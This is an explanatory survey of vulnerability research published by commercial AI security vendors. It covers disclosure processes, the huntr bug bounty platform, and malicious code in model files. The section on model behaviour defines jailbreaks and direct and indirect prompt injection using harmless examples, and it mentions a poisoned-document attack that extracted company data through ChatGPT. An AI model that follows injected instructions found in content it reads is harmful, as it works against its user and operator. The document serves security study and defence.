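# Vulnerability research published by commercial AI security vendors

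## What AI security vendors publish and how flaws are reported

AI security vendors sell products or services to protect AI systems. Some are specialist start-ups, and others are divisions of larger security firms. Their researchers look for weaknesses in other organisations' AI products and publish what they find: bugs in the open-source programs used to train and run models, model files that carry malicious code, prompts that bypass a chatbot's safeguards, and ways of making an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act for its user) harm that user.

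The firms that report these flaws also sell protection against them. When HiddenLayer, a vendor in Austin, Texas, announced a $100 million investment in September 2026, it credited its research team with underpinning the company's growth and counted "dozens of vulnerabilities" among the team's results (HiddenLayer, 2026). A commercial motive does not make a finding false. How much a report adds to knowledge depends mostly on the kind of evidence in it. Anyone with a copy of a published program can check whether a reported bug exists, but outsiders have far less evidence for judging a vendor's claim that a secret prompt defeats every leading model.

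### The publishers and their owners

Finding flaws and founding companies are closely linked in AI security. Nolan (2026), in *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue*, described how Denis Shilov thought of a prompt in late 2024 that would get past the safety filters of every leading model. He later raised money for a security start-up in Paris. Other founders came from universities. Harvard academics set up Robust Intelligence in 2019, according to investor Sequoia Capital's page *Robust Intelligence*. Invariant Labs spun out of ETH Zurich in 2024, as SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025) reported. Zenity's two founders had worked together at Microsoft, according to CTech, and Protect AI described its founders as AI leaders from Amazon and Oracle.

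Large security companies have since bought most of the specialists. Cisco moved first, with Robust Intelligence. A notice in Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024) put completion at 24 September 2024; another Cisco page gives October, but the dated notice is the better guide. Five more deals followed in 2025:

- Snyk (2025), which sells tools for securing software, announced its purchase of Invariant Labs on 24 June.
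- Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July.
- Cato Networks (2025) announced on 3 September that it had bought Aim Security, a firm that SecurityWeek's *Cato Networks Acquires AI Security Firm Aim Security* dated to 2022.
- Check Point (2025) agreed on 16 September to buy Lakera. It completed the deal in the fourth quarter for about $190 million net cash, as Check Point (2026) told its shareholders.
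- Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX on 3 November, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zscaler acquires Splx to enhance AI app inspection and protection* (2025). SPLX was then two years old, going by the founding date in SecurityWeek's *Zscaler Acquires AI Security Company SPLX*.

Three of the better-known specialists remain independent, and all three raised money in 2026. HiddenLayer raised $100 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). Zenity raised $125 million in August, as its backer Intel Capital announced in *Zenity Raises $125 Million*. NeuralTrust raised $20 million in June, according to AI World's *Barcelona's NeuralTrust closes $20M seed to build the control layer* (2026).

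| Company | Founding | Product and research | Owner | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer | 2022 | Checks models for tampering, tests them, watches live systems; in-house research team | Independent | SiliconANGLE; HiddenLayer |
| Protect AI | By former Amazon and Oracle AI leaders | Inventories and secures machine-learning software; threat research team | Palo Alto Networks (July 2025) | Protect AI; Palo Alto Networks |
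| Robust Intelligence | 2019, by Harvard academics | Automated model testing and an "AI Firewall"; jailbreak research | Cisco (September 2024) | Sequoia Capital; Cisco |
| Lakera | — | Protection for AI agents and applications | Check Point (fourth quarter of 2025) | Check Point |
| Invariant Labs | 2024, from ETH Zurich | Security rules for agents, scans of their tools; research on agent attacks | Snyk (June 2025) | SiliconANGLE; Snyk |
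| Aim Security | 2022 | Platform for safer company use of AI | Cato Networks (September 2025) | SecurityWeek; Cato Networks |
| Zenity | 2021, by former Microsoft colleagues | Security for AI agents; Zenity Labs | Independent | CTech; Intel Capital |
| NeuralTrust | 2022, in Barcelona | Controls for AI agents; jailbreak research | Independent | AI World; NeuralTrust |
| SPLX | 2023 | Automated attack tests, inventories of AI systems, runtime filters | Zscaler (November 2025) | SecurityWeek; SiliconANGLE |

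Security firms that cover all kinds of software, such as JFrog, Oligo and OX Security, also publish research on flaws in AI software.

Ownership matters when one finding seems to support another. Protect AI's researchers and Unit 42, a threat intelligence group, now both work for Palo Alto Networks, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Ownership is more awkward when a model developer buys a firm that tests models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, a start-up whose software helps customers find security problems in AI models.

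### From private report to public alert

In ordinary software, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a security property the product is meant to keep, such as only the owner being able to read a file. Vulnerabilities are usually handled through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2025) traces what happens to reported vulnerabilities in projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, using 3,798 security advisories (public notices of a flaw and its fix) and 4,033 reports from bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws).

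Whoever finds a flaw first reports it to the project's maintainers, directly or through a bounty platform, usually with a proof of concept that demonstrates it. The maintainers then try to reproduce the flaw. If they accept the report, they write a fix, and the details stay private until the fix is ready.

The flaw then needs an identifier on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to issue identifiers, reserves one and later publishes a record under it. Software companies and some bounty platforms act as CNAs. One such platform is huntr, which Protect AI bought and refocused on machine-learning software. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government service, takes the record from the CVE list and adds severity and product data. GitHub copies NVD entries into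 its own advisory database. After GitHub staff review an advisory, an automatic tool, Dependabot, alerts the projects that use the affected code.

Most records reach the NVD quickly, but delays can occur at every stage. Of 1,623 CVEs that began as bounty reports and reached the NVD, about 65% appeared there within a day of the report's publication and another 18% within two weeks. Ayala and colleagues also found 47 CVEs with no NVD entry at all. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE programme, attributed most of these gaps to CNAs that had not published their records. One of the missing entries was for a critical flaw in dompdf, a program that converts web pages to PDF. Its CVE number had been marked "reserved" since 2021, so no alert went out. The researchers examined 100 popular projects that depend on dompdf and found that 61 still relied on vulnerable versions. GitHub also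 had a backlog of about 200,000 advisories awaiting review in November 2023, though many were old imports that its staff may never have meant to examine.

A CVE is thus decent evidence that a flaw is real, but its absence is only weak evidence against the flaw. All 250 CVE-bearing bounty reports that Ayala and colleagues read by hand included a proof of concept, most often a video or screenshots. Among 250 bounty reports without a CVE, 70% recorded no reason for its absence. In another 20%, the maintainers pointed to a fix or said that a patch had made the attack impossible, which the researchers rejected as a reason because people still run the older versions. They accepted only the reason given in the remaining 10%, that the flaw posed little threat. The system also favours flaws that are easy to show on a screen. Maintainers only gave thanks or did not reply in 55% of cases where the main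 evidence was a video or screenshots, compared with 21% where it was a special input file that crashed the program.

A CVE's severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The CNA or the NVD's analysts answer fixed questions about whether the attack works over a network, how difficult it is, whether it needs an account or some action by the victim, and how badly it damages the secrecy, integrity and availability of data. A formula turns the answers into a number. Under version 3.1, an easy attack over the network that needs neither an account nor a victim's help and gives complete control of the affected system scores 9.8. If the victim must first open a file, the same attack scores 8.8, which moves it from "critical" to "high". These base scores measure how bad an attack could be, not how many people run the software or whether anyone has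 attacked it. Analysts can also answer the questions differently and give the same flaw different scores.

### Errors in code and failures of model behaviour

Much of what AI security vendors report fits this system easily. Protect AI's researchers found a file inclusion flaw in MLflow, a widely used program for managing machine-learning projects. This type of flaw lets an attacker choose which file a program opens, because the code doesn't check the request properly. Protect AI warned that the flaw in MLflow could give an attacker full access to a company's cloud account. Developers fix such an error by releasing a new version with a better check, and users can tell from the version number whether they have the fix.

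Jailbreaks and prompt injections work differently. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a company might configure a cooking assistant to discuss only vegetarian food. The assistant refuses to give a recipe for beef stew, but when the user asks for a short story about a cook, it includes the recipe in the dialogue. Researchers call a jailbreak universal if, as Nolan put it, people can reuse it to bypass any model's guardrails.

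Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text. For example, a translation service might instruct a model to translate each customer's words into French, and a customer might get a limerick by telling the model to write one instead. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content the model reads, and the victim is the user. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page where the page's author has hidden an instruction to mention penguins, and the summary then mentions them. That result is harmless, but if the assistant can also send email or open private files, the page's author could use it to do those things.

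These failures come from how the model processes text, not from a missing check in the code. The model takes in the operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of the web page as one sequence of words, and its training affects only how likely it is to follow the right part. A developer can train the model against a known attack or filter its input, but a reworded attack may still get through. The model's output is also usually partly random, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. These defenses lower the success rate of attacks, but seldom to zero. Some of the damage can be prevented with an ordinary code change. If an injected instruction matters only because the assistant can send email without asking, the operator can remove that permission in code. People disagree about whether a jailbreak with no such consequence belongs in the CVE list at all.

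### Kinds of evidence

A vendor's report is more persuasive when it names its target, outsiders have reproduced the result, the product's owner has confirmed it, and a fix has followed. The owner's confirmation is especially persuasive because admitting a flaw harms the owner, while the vendor benefits from claiming one. Few reports meet all four conditions, which are much easier to meet with some kinds of evidence than with others.

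Confirmed code flaws are the easiest findings to verify, because the report identifies a program and its affected versions, the maintainers have accepted it, and anyone can compare the code before and after the fix. A confirmed flaw may still matter little if it is in a feature that hardly anyone uses.

Vendors also scan public repositories where people share models. They run a model scanner, a program that inspects model files for signs of malicious code, and report how many files it flagged. A flagged file is only suspected of being malicious. The count becomes evidence once the vendor lists the files, explains the rule that flagged them and says how many a person examined. The evidence is stronger if the site then removes the files.

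Many jailbreak reports rest on a single demonstration of one technique on a few models, with some screenshots of the answers. NeuralTrust cited two of its own jailbreaks, Echo Chamber and Semantic Chaining, when it announced its 2026 funding. A demonstration is useful because it can show that an attack is possible, but it doesn't show how often the attack works. For defenders to judge that, the report needs to include the exact model version, the date, the number of failed attempts and enough detail for someone outside the company to repeat the test.

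The attack success rate is meant to show how often attacks work, as the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, that a test counts as successful. These two denominators can give very different figures for the same model. If an attack works on 10% of independent attempts, an attacker who tries ten times per request will succeed at least once on about 65% of requests (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The rate also depends on which requests the testers chose and on the judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful), so a percentage means very little without a description of the test method.

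Attacks on deployed products test a complete system, including its filters, permissions and connections to other services. Intel Capital described one from Zenity in which a poisoned document uploaded to ChatGPT could exploit the connection to a company's Google Drive or SharePoint to extract sensitive data. Outsiders can rarely rerun such an attack once the owner has changed the service, so they must rely mainly on the owner's confirmation and the record of a fix to verify it.

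The last kind is observed exploitation, where a vendor reports that real attackers have used a flaw. These reports bear most directly on risk but are often the hardest for outsiders to verify, because the proof is in traffic logs and customers' systems that the vendor does not share. Suspicious traffic may also come from other researchers probing the same flaw. A named victim, stolen data that its owner recognises, or a second organisation that independently saw the same attack would each rule out that explanation.

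## Bug bounty reports on machine-learning software: huntr from 2023 to 2026

From August 2023 to June 2026, researchers could earn money by reporting security flaws in open-source AI software to huntr, a bug bounty platform owned first by Protect AI and then by Palo Alto Networks. Huntr asked for a working demonstration of each flaw and gave the software's maintainers the chance to confirm it, so its reports are among the easiest vendor findings to verify. Academics have studied thousands of them. The most common flaws were familiar programming errors in the tools people use to build and run models.

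### From open-source software in general to AI

Adam Nygate, the founder of 418Sec, started huntr as huntr.dev in 2020. It covered all kinds of open-source software. Huntr initially instructed contributors to file each flaw in a numbered folder under the name of the affected package, such as a JavaScript library. By 2022 huntr.dev was the world's fifth-largest issuer of CVE identifiers and had a network of more than 10,000 researchers, according to Protect AI.

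The rewards were small. Ayala and colleagues recorded the payments for 1,000 bounty reports, chosen at random from a collection in which about three-quarters of the reports came from huntr. Reporting a flaw that received a CVE earned $56.67 on average, and fixing one earned $4.95. The average bounty on HackerOne, a larger platform, was about $1,000.

Protect AI announced on 8 August 2023 that it had bought huntr.dev. The first contest under the new owner offered $50,000 for flaws in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. Novinson (2023) reported that more than 125 AI projects were in scope at the start. Huntr dropped other software and told the maintainers of those projects that it would pay existing bounties only on reports validated by 30 November 2023.

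Huntr still accepted ordinary software flaws if they affected AI systems, but it might pay up to ten times as much for a flaw that let an attacker read or alter a model or its training data.

Novinson reported that Protect AI also planned to feed huntr's disclosures into AI Radar, its main security tool, and that customers would learn of flaws weeks before the public did. Early warning lets customers switch off a vulnerable feature before a fix exists. But an unfixed flaw is more likely to leak when more people know about it, and maintainers may not have expected a vendor's customers to be told. Huntr's later rules allowed only the reporter, the maintainers and the site's administrators to see a private report, so customers may have received warnings without the details.

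### How a report became a CVE

The September 2025 version of huntr's *Participation Guidelines* sets out four stages. Suppose a researcher finds that an AI tool on huntr's list lets one customer open another's projects. On 1 March she fills in huntr's form, explains how she installed the tool, and attaches a short script that demonstrates the flaw on her own copy. Huntr would reject a demonstration on someone else's hosted version.

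Huntr then invites the tool's maintainers to accept or reject the report. If they don't answer, huntr's staff decide within 45 days, by 15 April. An accepted report earns the researcher a bounty and, where appropriate, a CVE. Maintainers can object to a CVE, and huntr usually respects their wishes, but it reserves the right to overrule them if a flaw puts many users at serious risk.

In the third stage, the maintainers write a fix and tell huntr which code change contains it. They also earn a bounty, unless the researcher supplies the fix and earns it instead. On 30 May, 90 days after the report arrived, huntr queues the report for publication along with any CVE. Maintainers can ask for more time, but publication no longer depends on a fix. After the 2023 sale, huntr had said it wanted to be able to publish reports even if maintainers were uncooperative or did not respond.

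Getting a response from maintainers could be hard. In a public GitHub issue, one user urged a project's maintainers to read reports of several serious flaws awaiting review on huntr. Because the reports were private, the user could post only links and explained how a maintainer could sign in to read them. An automated assistant replied with a general offer of help, then asked a maintainer to take a look.

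*A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2024) describes two surveys of maintainers. In the first, of 51 who had confirmed flaws through huntr, 33 listed better security for their project as a benefit, while 22 complained of spam or low-quality reports. In the second, 90 maintainers ranked the benefits and problems. They valued private disclosure most. Their biggest complaint was about reporters who cared more about money or CVEs than about security, followed by pressure to review reports quickly. One maintainer worried that a slow reply might tempt a reporter to publish the flaw or exploit it.

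Most of these maintainers had used huntr before it narrowed its focus to AI. The researchers also recruited people who had confirmed at least one flaw, so the survey excludes those who ignored huntr and probably overstates how useful the platform was to the average project.

### Serious flaws in AI tools

Protect AI collected huntr's findings into regular vulnerability reports, which the security press covered. Protect AI's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Platforms* (2024) promoted a January 2024 press article about flaws in MLflow and other popular tools. Four of the MLflow flaws were critical, according to OODA Loop, a security news site.

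One of the four flaws was a path traversal error. A server that stores model files usually lets users request a file by name, then adds that name to the path of its storage folder and opens the result. If the program doesn't check the name, an attacker can supply one that leads out of the folder and read other files on the server, which may include passwords or cloud keys. Another flaw let attackers bypass MLflow's existing check on file paths. Such checks often fail because the same path can be written in many ways. It is safer to work out the final location first and refuse anything outside the permitted folder.

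A different error affected MLflow's recipes, which are templates for common machine-learning tasks. Loading a malicious recipe configuration could run an attacker's code, although users would expect the file to contain only settings. MLflow's developers fixed all four critical flaws in version 2.9.2.

In 2024, SecurityWeek's *Easily Exploitable Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Tools* reported that users of Lunary, a toolkit for applications based on language models, could open projects belonging to organisations they had no permission to access. A server can prevent this by checking, on every request, that the user belongs to the organisation that owns the project. In October 2024, *Security Vulnerabilities in Open-Source AI and ML Models Exposed* (Apostol, 2024) described two more flaws in Lunary with CVSS scores of 9.1.

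SecurityWeek's article covered 32 flaws from huntr, about a dozen of them critical. Two were in Qdrant, a database that AI applications use for search, and could let attackers overwrite any file on the server and perhaps take it over completely. Only one flaw scored 10. It was in Intel Neural Compressor, a program that shrinks models so they run faster, and Intel had fixed it in mid-May. Protect AI said it had told all the maintainers at least 45 days before publishing its report. That is half the 90 days in huntr's later guidelines, although Protect AI also said it was working with maintainers to release fixes before publication.

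These errors are typical of what researchers reported. In *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, Ayala and Garcia (2025) presented preliminary results from 6,427 huntr reports on AI and other software. The five commonest types of flaw in AI software made up about a third of the total:

| Type of error | Share of AI flaws | What an attacker can do |
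|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 11.3% | Reach files outside the folder that the program should use |
| Improper access control | 7.6% | Use data or functions reserved for other people |
| Denial of service | 5.9% | Use up the program's resources until it stops responding |
| Operating-system command injection | 5.5% | Run commands on the server |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 4.2% | Save a script that runs in other users' browsers |

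Web developers have dealt with all five for decades. Arguably, a path traversal error in an AI tool is no more interesting than one in an online shop and reveals nothing about how models behave. Protect AI nevertheless presented such flaws as evidence of a new kind of risk in the "AI supply chain". The reports also covered both widely used programs such as MLflow and much smaller ones, and a high CVSS score does not indicate how widely a program is used.

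AI tools often hold valuable models, private training data and keys to a company's cloud account. Somebody who can overwrite a model file on a badly protected server can change what the model does without a clever prompt. Ayala and Garcia found that some of the common errors, such as denial of service, don't match the list of top machine-learning risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. A company that prepared only for the risks on that list would miss flaws that researchers regularly find. Huntr's reports were therefore useful for ordinary software security, but they are weak evidence for the more exotic threats that vendors of AI security products promise to stop.

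The severity ratings also call for caution. Ayala and Garcia found that 72% of the AI flaws were rated high or critical, compared with 43% in the earlier collection of bounty reports from huntr and HackerOne. AI software may really have had worse flaws, but a more severe flaw usually earns a larger bounty, and huntr's staff tended to set minor reports aside as informational. Maintainers in the 2024 surveys also complained that reporters overstated severity.

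### Why half the flaws appeared unfixed

Ayala and Garcia found that 49.5% of AI flaws with a severity rating remained unfixed after disclosure, while 99.7% of flaws in other software had a fix. (One of their slides gives the unfixed share for other software as 0.03%, but 99.7% implies 0.3%.) They took the gap as a sign that AI flaws are more complex and harder to patch. In a conference talk, *Highlighting the Uniqueness and Prevalence of OSS AI/ML Vulnerabilities*, Ayala also told developers that AI flaws are harder to fix. No full paper seems to have followed the poster.

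A change in huntr's publication rules could account for much of the gap. The reports on other software date from September 2021 to September 2023, and the AI reports from September 2023 to February 2025. Ayala and colleagues explained in their first study that, in the earlier period, nobody could view a report until the maintainers had provided a fix. An unfixed flaw therefore had almost no chance of entering the sample. After the sale, huntr moved towards publishing reports after a set time, with or without a fix.

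Suppose that maintainers fix 50 of every 100 valid flaws in both AI and other software. Researchers would see 50 reports and calculate a fix rate of 100% if huntr published only fixed flaws, but would see 100 reports and calculate 50% if it published all valid flaws after 90 days. These hypothetical figures are very close to the real ones, even though the maintainers behave identically in both cases.

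The rules may also be why AI reports seemed to take longer. Their average turnaround was 85.7 days, and 81.5% took between one and three months. About half of the earlier bounty reports with CVEs reached a conclusion within two weeks. If the researchers counted the days until disclosure, as seems likely from the data they collected, the average of just under 90 days mostly reflects huntr's timetable rather than how fast maintainers worked.

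Researchers could test whether AI flaws are harder to fix by comparing them with flaws in other software on a platform that publishes both after the same delay. Huntr can't provide that comparison because it had already dropped other software when it changed its practice.

The 49.5% figure still matters by itself because attackers could read about many flaws for which huntr's records showed no fix. The true share of unfixed flaws may be somewhat lower, since huntr relied on maintainers to report fixes and some may not have done so.

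Ayala and Garcia also found that 44.4% of the CVE identifiers assigned to AI flaws were missing from the NVD, which meant that many users of the affected software would never receive an automatic alert. In the earlier study, only 24 of 1,647 bounty reports with CVEs (about 1.5%) lacked an NVD entry. The researchers partly attributed the increase to NIST, the US agency that runs the NVD, which they said had stopped taking in CVEs in 2024. However, the article they cited was about delays in analysing CVEs, and the NVD normally lists a new CVE before it is analysed. Another possible cause is unpublished CVE records, which MITRE had blamed for most of the gaps in the earlier study. Huntr or its owner would normally have been responsible for publishing the records for huntr's reports.

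### The flood of AI-written reports

By 2025 language models had made it very easy to write a convincing report of a vulnerability, real or not. The developers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a huge number of devices, were among the first to complain. More than 15% of the reports they received had once described a real vulnerability, but the share fell below 5% in 2025, according to SoftwareSeni's *curl bug bounty shutdown and the open source incidents that proved the problem is real*. This means that the average number of reports they had to read to find one real flaw rose from less than seven to more than 20.

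Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Other programmes soon had the same problem. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a large commercial platform, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were wrong or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its programme in April. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded rewards for open-source projects, stopped accepting submissions, and Google refused AI-generated reports to its open-source programme, according to an article reposted on longform.social.

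AI can also help people find real flaws. HackerOne's chief executive told reporters that her company was seeing better AI-assisted submissions. According to SoftwareSeni, experts at the company AISLE used AI to find 12 previously unknown flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They checked the results before reporting them and sent the maintainers no invalid reports. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from an industry group, says that language models can give developers security expertise they would otherwise lack.

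Language models are less reliable at judging how serious a reported flaw is. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 huntr reports whose severity had already been agreed between researchers and software makers. The best prompting method classified the severity of 49.58% of the reports correctly, only about ten percentage points better than rating every report "medium". Every combination of model and prompting method overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

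Feng and colleagues argue that the way people write reports misleads the models. Reporters describe what a flaw could lead to, but under the CVSS rules, a score should reflect only the damage that the report supports. One report showed that a site let people change their email address without entering a password. A leading model, tested separately, scored the flaw as if it let an attacker take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. The eight models in the main test were all fairly old, and newer ones may do better overall. The official scores may also be part of the problem. The two published ratings disagreed for three of the four reports that the researchers examined closely.

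Huntr also had trouble with poor reports. In *huntr.com discontinued*, the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that oversees many open-source projects, announced that it would no longer accept reports from huntr because "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Huntr had offered bounties for flaws in some Apache projects, and the foundation had looked at the reports as a courtesy, although it had its own reporting process. By then most of the reports it received from any source involved a language model, but those from huntr seemed especially careless. The foundation also complained that huntr offered no good way to manage the reports automatically. It told huntr about the decision and received no reply.

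The foundation published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much worse huntr's reports were than the rest. It suggested that people might have turned to huntr because other bounty programmes had closed. This is plausible, since people who generate reports for money have good reason to move to a platform that still pays.

### Closure and the archive

Palo Alto Networks took over huntr in July 2025. Huntr stopped accepting ordinary bug reports for open-source software on 30 June 2026 and locked the remaining reports on 31 July. It said that one major reason was to spare maintainers the work of reviewing reports. In its announcement, *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, huntr also complained about delays, duplicate reports and arguments over CVSS scores, but it did not mention AI-written reports. Its separate programme for flaws in model file formats stayed open.

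Huntr now runs contests, launched on 12 June, instead of taking bug reports. Contestants try to make an AI agent, such as a mock stockbroking assistant, do something forbidden in a closed test environment, and those at the top of the leaderboard win cash. The system automatically checks whether each attack worked, which removes the problem of false reports. The switch to contests also changes who benefits. A report on MLflow led to a fix that all of MLflow's users could install, but nobody outside Palo Alto Networks uses the mock assistant. Huntr says it is helping to strengthen the defences in Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' AI security product.

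Reports not fully processed by 31 July will stay private, and huntr will pay no more bounties on them. Some may describe real flaws that remain unfixed. The people who submitted them can still contact the maintainers directly. Huntr advised projects to move to other reporting systems, such as the one built into GitHub. Curl's developers had tried GitHub after ending their bounty. In *curl security moves again* (2026), they listed features they had missed there and said they might have acted differently had they known about the gaps.

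Huntr promised researchers and maintainers access to their old reports until 30 August 2026 and would not guarantee it after the end of October. In late August its blog was still online at a Palo Alto Networks address, with articles about individual flaws, including one in the machine-learning library Keras. CVE records and GitHub's advisories don't depend on huntr's website, but they cover only part of the archive. Every GitHub advisory mentioning huntr that Ayala and colleagues examined had a CVE, but at least 85 huntr reports from the same months of 2023 had neither a CVE nor an advisory.

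Even when a flaw has a CVE, its description is usually only a few hundred characters long, while the original report explains how to reproduce the flaw. Feng and colleagues plan to release the severity ratings and identifiers of the reports they collected, including 1,061 from huntr, but will not republish the code that demonstrated the flaws.

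## Malicious code and backdoors in model files

Huntr kept paying for flaws in model files after it stopped taking ordinary bug reports. A model file stores a trained model so that others can use it without repeating the training. It consists mostly of weights, the numbers the model learned. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted more than 1.8 million models by 2025. With several popular formats, the program that loads the weights into memory may also run code that the uploader put in the file.

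### How loading a model can run code

Pickle, Python's native format for saving objects, is the most dangerous of the popular formats. A pickle file is a small program for rebuilding an object. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that Python carries out the file's instructions one by one. Some instructions create a number or a list. Others import a Python function by name or call an imported function with values stored in the file.

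Model libraries have legitimate uses for these instructions, such as calling a library's own function to arrange the stored weights in a table. But pickle lets the file's author choose almost any Python function, including those that run operating-system commands. The commands run as soon as the victim loads the file, with the victim's access to documents and passwords. PyTorch, the main library for developing models, usually saves them as ZIP archives with a pickle file inside.

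SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, holds only weights, so the loader never has to call a function that the file's author chose. Security specialists consider the format safe after independent audits, although someone could still change the weights to make a model misbehave.

Keras, another library for building models, lets developers include a Lambda layer, a step in the model that runs arbitrary Python code. The code can run when someone loads the model or when the model makes a prediction. The developers of Keras addressed this in version 2.13. Mevlüt Akçam, a researcher on huntr, later found that a malformed Keras file could run code on loading despite the library's safety features, a flaw listed as CVE-2025-1550.

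Experts disagree about whether GGUF, a format for running language models efficiently, is secure. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) rated it secure because it allows only predefined operations. JFrog warned in 2025 that attackers could craft GGUF models that run code when the model makes a prediction. Both could be right if the weakness is in a program that reads the files rather than in the format.

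An ONNX file stores a model's weights and its computation graph, which defines the mathematical operations that turn an input into an answer. These operations don't normally run commands on the computer, though developers can distribute extra compiled code alongside the model. The main danger is that someone could edit the graph to change the model's answers.

Some formats, including those of Keras and NVIDIA's NeMo, are archives. If a loader unpacks an archive without checking the file names, it may write files outside the intended folder. Huntr encouraged its researchers to look for this error, which is closely related to the path traversal flaws in MLflow.

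### Unsafe files, demonstrations and attacks

Vendors often announce how many dangerous models they have found, but they count different things. An unsafe file can run code when somebody loads it, whatever the code does. A proof of concept runs harmless code, such as a command to open the calculator, to show that an attack is possible. A real attack is meant to harm the people who load the file.

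In 2024, Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* reported a scan of more than 400,000 models on Hugging Face. The scan found 3,354 that could run code when loaded or used, and Hugging Face's scanner had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe. Protect AI didn't say how many were harmful, but it described in detail one suspicious Keras model that contacted a web address, downloaded a program and ran it.

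Hugging Face adopted Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, in October 2024. By April 2025, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, the company had checked 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 issues in 51,700 models, an average of almost seven issues per flagged model. Protect AI again gave no count of harmful models. Guardian flags any code execution "regardless of intent", because attackers can disguise harmful code as something innocent. This rule is sensible for customers who want to block anything doubtful, but the resulting counts don't show how common attacks are.

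In February 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported around 100 models with "real, harmful payloads". JFrog conceded in the same post that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that they could run code. It then told Ars Technica that only 10 of the models were "truly malicious", according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*.

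Even some of those 10 may have been experiments. JFrog's main example was a model from a user called baller423. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets whoever controls a remote computer send commands to the victim's. The remote address belonged to a South Korean research network. A user called star23 had uploaded a nearly identical model, with a warning not to download it. JFrog thought researchers might have made both models, but said they should not have published working attack code that connected to a real address. To investigate, JFrog connected a decoy computer containing fake secrets. The connection lasted about a day, and nobody sent a command.

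JFrog has also presented its own demonstrations as examples of threats. The company said its researchers had uploaded one model from an account called MustEr to show a way past Hugging Face's scanner. *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, a JFrog product documentation page, lists another MustEr model as a "malicious package" found by JFrog's scanner. In 2025 JFrog cited a third, which opens the Windows calculator, as a threat with "clear malicious intent" that other scanners had failed to label properly. JFrog's researchers presumably uploaded all three.

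ReversingLabs, which sells software security tools, reported two more models with reverse shells in 2025. The files were damaged, but the harmful code ran before the loader reached the damage. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged them. ReversingLabs said the models looked more like a proof of concept for a new method. The files also used an unusual compression format that stopped PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them, so an ordinary user would probably have seen only an error. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to check damaged files.

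Other vendors described payloads that were more obviously useful to criminals. HiddenLayer's *Pickle Strike* (2022) analysed three pickle files from public repositories that installed Cobalt Strike, Metasploit and Mythic. Intruders use these tools to control computers they have broken into, but companies also hire testers who use them with permission. HiddenLayer acknowledged this ambiguity eight weeks later in its *Machine Learning Threat Roundup* (2023), which said that people had hijacked some models for security evaluations. Rapid7, another security company, described a stronger candidate for a real attack than a model labelled "do not download". It reported that malicious actors had used PyTorch files on Hugging Face to spread remote access trojans, programs that secretly give an intruder control of a computer.

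### How academic counts compare

Zhao and colleagues searched for malicious models with a tool called MalHug. They ran it for three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The copy contained 705,991 model repositories, 133,058 of them empty. MalHug extracted suspicious code from the files and traced what the code did, such as collecting data and sending it to an outside address. Researchers then reviewed the results by hand.

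MalHug found 91 malicious models, or about one in 6,300 of the repositories that contained files. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. The total includes some proofs of concept, and at least ten models came from star23, whom JFrog had already suspected of being a researcher. MalHug also found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. One of them stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser and sent them to a remote server, which is hard to explain as a harmless demonstration.

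| Source | Examined | Flagged | Harmful | What the code did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, 2022 | Individual cases | 3 | 3 installed attack tools; intent unclear | Gave remote control of the computer |
| Protect AI, 2024 | Over 400,000 models | 3,354 | No total; one case described | Downloaded and ran a program |
| JFrog, 2024 | New uploads; no total | About 100 | 10, by its own later count | Opened a reverse shell in the main example |
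| Protect AI, 2025 | 4.47 million model versions | 51,700 models | No total | No breakdown |
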